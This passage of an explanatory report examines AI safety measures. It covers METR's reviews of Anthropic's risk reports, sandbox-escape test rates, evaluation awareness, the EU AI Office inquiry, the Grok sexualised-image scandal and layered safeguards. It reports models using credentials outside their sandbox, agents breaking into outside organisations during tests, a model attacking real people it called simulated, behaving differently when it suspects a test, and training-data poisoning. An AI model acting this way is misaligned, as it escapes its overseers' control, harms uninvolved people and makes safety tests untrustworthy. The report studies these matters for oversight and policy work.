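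This evidence makes an honest mistake a less likely explanation, but it does not prove that Mythos 5 "knew" the people were real, because a model's answer to a direct question may not match whatever guided it during the task. It is also a problem for monitors that read reasoning, because they may accept a plausible but false excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

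### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report covers its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 that was slightly more capable overall. The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that the previous rating was "very low".

The report supports the rating with eight claims. The most important are that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if something went wrong. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if staff are using a model whose misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts. In the most dangerous case, where the misalignment is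 both unknown and pervasive, it thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to do so.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

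The reason matters because capability changes faster than the other parts of the argument. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of being misaligned enough to try, and safeguards that would miss the attempt 40% of the time. If these are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.2%. If the next model is certain to have the ability and nothing else changes, the risk is 4%. A company could therefore move from low risk to high risk without its safeguards getting any worse.

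In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

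METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the internal version of the risk report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Mowshowitz's commentary lists an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Anthropic had also failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse. That classifier monitors customers, not agents, but the lapse shows that a monitor can stop covering something without anyone realising.

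METR's review was fairly brief and based solely on the internal report, so the reviewers could judge Anthropic's argument but not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. After Anthropic commented on the review, METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions.

METR had reached similar conclusions before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from earlier Claude models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited. METR's main disagreement in a March 2026 review was that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. In May 2026, METR accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a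 "no". Anthropic's being right about the level of risk several times doesn't show that its methods would detect a change.

Better access may help. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had given six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors, and that it could not veto their published risk analysis. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

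### Mythos 5.2 and the problem of recognisable tests

In November 2026, Anthropic published results for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and again rated the risk from misalignment as low. In one set of tests, it put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

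| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 39% is too large to be due to chance in any reasonably sized test. The gap between the two newer models is negligible, and Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to detect it reliably. The rates do not predict how often a model would escape in practice, because a properly secured sandbox should stop many of the attempts.

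Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. When the UK institute tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Developers hope to predict a model's wider behaviour from safety tests, and the prediction is sound if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If Anthropic's sandbox scenarios were as recognisable as the British ones, 960 out of 1,000 would arouse suspicion and 40 would not. If Mythos 5.2 broke the rules in 39% of those 40, the overall rate for Mythos 5, that would be about 16 violations. Another 15 among the remaining 960 would bring the total to 31, or 3.1%, matching the published figure. A model that broke the rules 3.1% of the time whether or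 not it suspected a test would produce the same figure, but Mythos 5.2 would in this case be far more dangerous in ordinary use.

Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and still act as it otherwise would. Thinking it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, as when Mythos 5 dismissed real people as simulated and attacked them. Test results could therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

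Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested influences a model's real choices. Investigators looked for such cases with interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity. They found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is stricter than the British one, which may be why the figure is lower. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot correct the 3.1% for the effect of awareness.

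In an earlier case, Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). The sandbox results alone cannot settle this, since both explanations predict a large drop in aggressive behaviour.

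OpenAI has also reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company monitors models during training and internal use as well as in fixed tests. Monitoring real work avoids the problem of artificial scenarios, but it works only if monitors can still read what an agent is doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found from the UK institute's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitoring may therefore become less dependable as developers come to need it more.

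### The EU's inquiry

The escapes have become an early test of the EU's power to enforce its AI Act. In October 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

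Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said publicly only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. If it found a violation, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal obstacle is that the act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the act applies that broadly. A broad exemption would protect ordinary experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory, but it would suit these cases poorly because the organisations the agents broke into had not agreed to take part in any research.

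## Which risks each tool covers

Each of the six tools covers only some of the risks. Monitoring, for example, can expose a break-in by an AI agent, but it cannot make a hiring tool fair or show a newspaper reader that a photograph is fake. Governments and companies still tend to present the tools together as one list of good practice.

### How the tools came to be listed together

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the text. The companies promised to:

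- red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report faults
- develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
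- use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Red-teaming and watermarking each had their own commitment, while the older tools had a smaller role. Bias was a topic for red teams, public reports and research, and access control appeared only as a way to protect model weights inside the company. The companies did not promise to check their training data or monitor their customers, although OpenAI was already doing both. The watermarking commitment did not cover text. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt.

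Three months later, shortly before the UK government hosted a summit on AI safety, its *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) set out nine processes. Six came from the July commitments. The three additions were monitoring for misuse, "data input controls and audits", and "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides beforehand what level of risk would make it add safeguards or pause.

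The British document's list includes data checks, but for a new purpose. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru counted faces to find out who was missing from a dataset, whereas the British document recommends looking for material that might give a model dangerous abilities. The government described its list as a potential menu for companies and did not recommend any particular combination of tools.

### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

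Eight more companies signed the American commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Anthropic met 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met 13%.

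Watermarking and provenance had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%, but this was inflated because many companies got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight companies whose models produced audio or images averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any commitment. Companies earned these points for having a marking system and working on common standards, so the scores do not show how many images carried a mark.

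Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of tests in every risk area named in the red-teaming commitment. Protection of model weights scored worst, with 11 companies at zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, and its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But the scoring was sometimes generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it partners with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

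The average is therefore a better measure of what outsiders can verify than of what companies did. It also doesn't measure whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have scored well for work it would have done anyway. The two researchers scored the companies separately and at first agreed on 76% of the scores. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the promise to "empower" safety teams.

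### 831 measures and the risks they are for

By 2025, the two government lists were part of a much larger literature. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 831 measures from 13 documents published since 2023, including the British one, and sorts them into 23 categories. Five of these categories roughly match the six tools.

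| Tool | Nearest category | Measures | Documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and bias review | Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Data check | Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Continuous monitoring | Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 |
| Access control | Access management | 23 | 7 |
| Watermark | Content safety controls | 22 | 6 |

Testing and auditing was the largest category, slightly ahead of general risk management and with five times as many measures as access control. These counts don't show how important each kind of measure is or how much companies use it, because they depend on how finely each document divides its advice. Two documents, NIST's guide to generative AI and the British list, supplied 45% of the measures. Saeri and colleagues chose the documents for their prominence, without a systematic search, and did not assess whether the measures work.

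Their most useful finding is that many of the measures are listed without the risk they should reduce. This makes the measures harder to choose and evaluate. Seven of the documents explicitly linked their measures to risks, two did so by implication and four did not. The seven were mostly long, so they account for 539 of the measures. The other 292, or 35%, come from documents without explicit links.

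The researchers tried sorting the measures by risk, but more of them fitted a scheme based partly on the stages of a system's life and partly on whether a measure acts on technology or on people. One reason may be that the same measure can affect several risks in different ways, which is easier to show in a table than in a list.

### Six tools against five risks

In the table below, "prevents" means a tool can make a harm less likely or less severe. "Reveals" means it shows people a fault or harm that they can then deal with, and "traces" means it helps them find out afterwards where something came from. A dash means little or no direct effect. None of these labels means that a tool gives complete protection.

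| Tool | Unfair or faulty results | Leakage of training data | Misuse | Deception by synthetic content | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | Reveals, prevents | Reveals, prevents | Prevents | — | May prevent |
| Bias review | Reveals | — | — | — | — |
| Access control | Prevents (weakly) | Prevents (weakly) | Prevents | Prevents (weakly) | — |
| Red-teaming | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals |
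| Watermark | — | — | Traces | Traces | — |
| Continuous monitoring | Reveals | Prevents (weakly) | Reveals, prevents | Prevents (weakly) | Reveals, prevents |

Addressing unfair results takes both data checks and bias reviews. A data check can find a gap before a developer pays to train a model, and reweighting can correct it, but a balanced dataset does not guarantee equal error rates. Only comparing results across groups, as a bias review does, can show whether error rates are equal. A red team may find an insulting answer about one group, but it does not measure how much results differ between groups in ordinary use. Access control helps only where a developer refuses to allow a whole type of use, such as choosing tenants.

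Data checks are most clearly useful against leakage, because removing duplicates from the training data removes one cause of copying. Usage limits only slow down someone who needs hundreds of attempts to extract a text, and a filter can block an answer that matches a known book or photograph. Neither removes the material from the model's weights, so both stop working if the developer publishes the weights.

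A company can act against misuse at several points, because a user with a harmful plan needs an account, a model with the necessary ability, and a way to send requests and receive answers. Data checks work best against plans that rely on rare knowledge, such as dangerous virology, and poorly against plans that rely on general skill, such as hacking. A watermark can link a harmful picture to the company whose system made it, and the company may then be able to find the user's account in its records.

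Once someone has posted a fake photograph, the watermark is the only one of the six tools that still helps viewers. Access control and monitoring can stop some fakes while users are making them, but only on services that use these tools. Data checks get a dash because a generator that can draw convincing streets and crowds can deceive people with a picture of a riot that never happened, even if its training data contained no dangerous material.

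Monitoring and red-teaming are the main tools for addressing misalignment. Access control limits who can use a model but does little to stop the model from doing something none of those people wanted. A sandbox restricts the model itself, but it is a separate safeguard from access control.

The entry for data checks and misalignment is the least certain. Fine-tuning on bad examples has made models misbehave on unrelated topics, so removing such examples might help. An attacker could also plant documents in the training data to make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite in their 2025 update, as few as 250 malicious documents were enough. A filter would have to be very good to prevent this. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the filter removed 70% of them, 300 would remain.

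### Why finding a fault does not fix it

Red-teaming has an entry for every risk in the table, but each entry is "reveals" because a test doesn't change the model. Suppose a red team finds 40 ways to get forbidden answers. If the developer retrains the model so that 30 of them no longer work, the retraining makes the model safer. If the developer instead releases the model unchanged, its users face the same 40 weaknesses as if nobody had tested it, and a leak of the results would increase the risk.

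Bias reviews have the same limitation. Data checks and monitoring can either provide information or act directly. A data check can count the women in a dataset, or reweight the pictures to change what the model learns. Monitoring can inform the company by logging a customer's requests, or use a classifier to stop an answer before the customer receives it. Access controls act directly, and a watermark changes the output itself, though only so that people can recognise it.

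A company still needs to test its filters, usage limits and monitors to find out which of them fail, because its own confidence in them is a poor guide. But "we red-teamed the model" is an incomplete answer to a question about safety. A buyer or regulator should also ask what the company changed as a result.

### The Grok images of early 2026

A scandal on the social network X at the start of 2026 is a test of the table. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Users can ask Grok's public account on the network questions or send it pictures to alter. According to The Independent, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users edit real photographs. Many asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions, and it posted the results publicly.

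Use of Grok to make images grew sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

The *Times* conservatively estimated that 41% of all these images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and its journalists checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which would mean about 3 million over 11 days.

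The figures differ partly because the *Times* counted only images of women, while the Center also counted men and children and included people in underwear or swimwear. Neither method could establish whether the person in a particular picture had consented. But even the lower figure is very large compared with the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted at its peak in 2023.

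The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is too definite, because 23,000 is not a minimum and the Center's definition of a sexualised image may be broader than the legal definition of abuse material.

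On 8 January, X limited image creation to users who pay for certain features. The following week, it announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not fulfil most requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither change applied to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

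Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. The British regulator, Ofcom, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January to determine whether X met its legal duties to assess the risk of illegal content, keep users from encountering it and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

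On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law limits what the regulator can do about standalone chatbots. Ofcom's powers, like X's restrictions, therefore covered the public network, where other people see the pictures, but not the app, where a user can make the same pictures and post them elsewhere.

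In October, Ofcom narrowed the British case to illegal content, saying this would let it proceed more quickly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article does not date those tests, so they do not show how Grok behaved by October.

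The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce the risks their services create. The EU's ban on AI tools for making such images did not take effect until December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. The events support enforcing existing rules, since the act already applied to X when the pictures appeared. But the act applies to X as a platform, while the new ban covers the tools themselves, including those that aren't attached to a social network.

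### What each tool could have done about Grok

The users intended the harm, so the case belongs under misuse. Bias review, the only tool with a dash for misuse, would not have helped. It might have found that Grok undressed women more readily than men, but it would have passed a system that undressed everyone equally.

Data checks would have helped less than the table suggests. Removing sexual images from the training data makes it harder for a model to draw naked bodies, but many of the requests were for bikinis, which appear in ordinary holiday photographs. The user also supplied the picture of the victim, so the model needed no training data about that person. Filtered language models have a similar weakness when a user pastes the missing information into the prompt.

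A red team could have found the problem in minutes, because Grok complied with plain-language requests and users did not need a jailbreak. The fault lasted for more than a week even though it was easy to find, and by early January anyone on X could see the results.

A watermark would have added little while the pictures were on Grok's own account, which already showed where they came from. It could have helped other platforms recognise copies. But a sexual picture can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a label does not remove the harm the way it might for a false news photograph. A list of hashes of reported images would be more useful for getting copies taken down.

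Continuous monitoring was the most promising tool. The *Times* used two AI models to sort half a million images without access to X's internal systems. The company could have run a similar check on each picture before Grok posted it. The check can't tell whether the person in the photograph has agreed to the edit, so it would also have blocked some people who wanted to edit pictures of themselves. That inconvenience is small compared with the harm to people whose pictures were edited without their consent.

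X also had information about the surge as it happened. On 6 January, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images. A company can interpret the same rise in activity as a success or an emergency, depending on what it has decided to look for.

X first used access control. Conger and colleagues report that limiting access to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. The limit was quick to introduce and didn't require anyone to judge individual images. But it selected users by whether they paid, which is weak evidence of what they wanted to do.

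Suppose 100,000 people each request ten images, half of them sexualised, and 5,000 of these people are subscribers who behave like everyone else. Limiting the feature to subscribers cuts the number of sexualised images by 95%, from 500,000 to 25,000. But half of all the images produced are still sexualised, and a woman whose photograph a subscriber chooses is no better protected than before. Payment details may deter some people by making them easier to identify. The limit also meant that X charged for a feature that people were abusing.

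The following week's rule addressed the risk better because it restricted what all users could request, whether or not they paid. It still depended on how Grok distinguished a bikini from a leotard.

The table's entries for misuse are fairly accurate, except the one for data checks. But they apply only if a company wants to use its tools. Musk publicised the image feature himself, and X took more than a week to restrict it. xAI was not among the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Signing would not have guaranteed a different result, because the commitments contain no promise to monitor users, and the one on protecting children does not specify what a company has to do.

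### How much several imperfect layers can stop

Every tool misses something, so developers combine several. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this approach, called defence in depth, with slices of Swiss cheese, in which a solid part of one slice covers a hole in another. The approach works less well when the tools miss the same risks.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests and has three safeguards that would each miss 10% of them if used alone. The table shows how many requests get past each safeguard.

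| How the misses overlap | Past the first | Past the second | Past all three | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The misses are independent | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Each later safeguard misses half of what reaches it | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 2.5% |
| All three miss the same requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those requests get past all three. If the second and third safeguards each miss half of the requests that got past the earlier ones, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as many. If all three miss the same requests, the second and third add nothing, and 10% get through. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same 10% miss rate in all three cases, so a company has to test them together to learn how many requests get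 through.

Safety tools miss the same cases when their failures have a common cause, such as shared training examples or a configuration error. A company's own decisions are another common cause. At X, the filters, access rules and monitoring all depended on the same management, so a decision to permit the images weakened every layer.

Outside regulators can add a layer of protection that does not depend on the company. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make advertisers and payment providers withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Outside enforcement is slow, but it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the company's own safeguards.

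Publishing a model's weights lets users bypass some of its safeguards. Suppose a model has three safeguards that miss independently of one another: a filter on the training data, a classifier on requests and a review of suspicious accounts. With all three in place, 0.1% of harmful requests succeed. For a user who runs the model at home, only the data filter still has an effect, so the share rises to 10%, and fine-tuning may raise it further.

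Extra layers also block more harmless requests. If three safeguards each independently block 1% of harmless requests, together they block about 3%. A company can reduce this by having an early safeguard only flag requests for closer review, as Anthropic does with its probe, but then that review has to catch the harmful ones.

The calculation so far treats each request as a single attempt, but a determined attacker will try again. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection attacks against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each had a 6.7% chance of success. An additional safeguard that independently stopped 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would cut that chance to 0.67%. The attacker would then need about 100 attempts, instead of ten, to have an even chance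 of success.

Those extra attempts give monitoring more chances to detect the attacker. If the company closed an account after 20 attempts, the attacker would have about a 13% chance of succeeding before the ban, compared with 75% without the additional safeguard. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can easily open another account, so the company also needs to control who can sign up.
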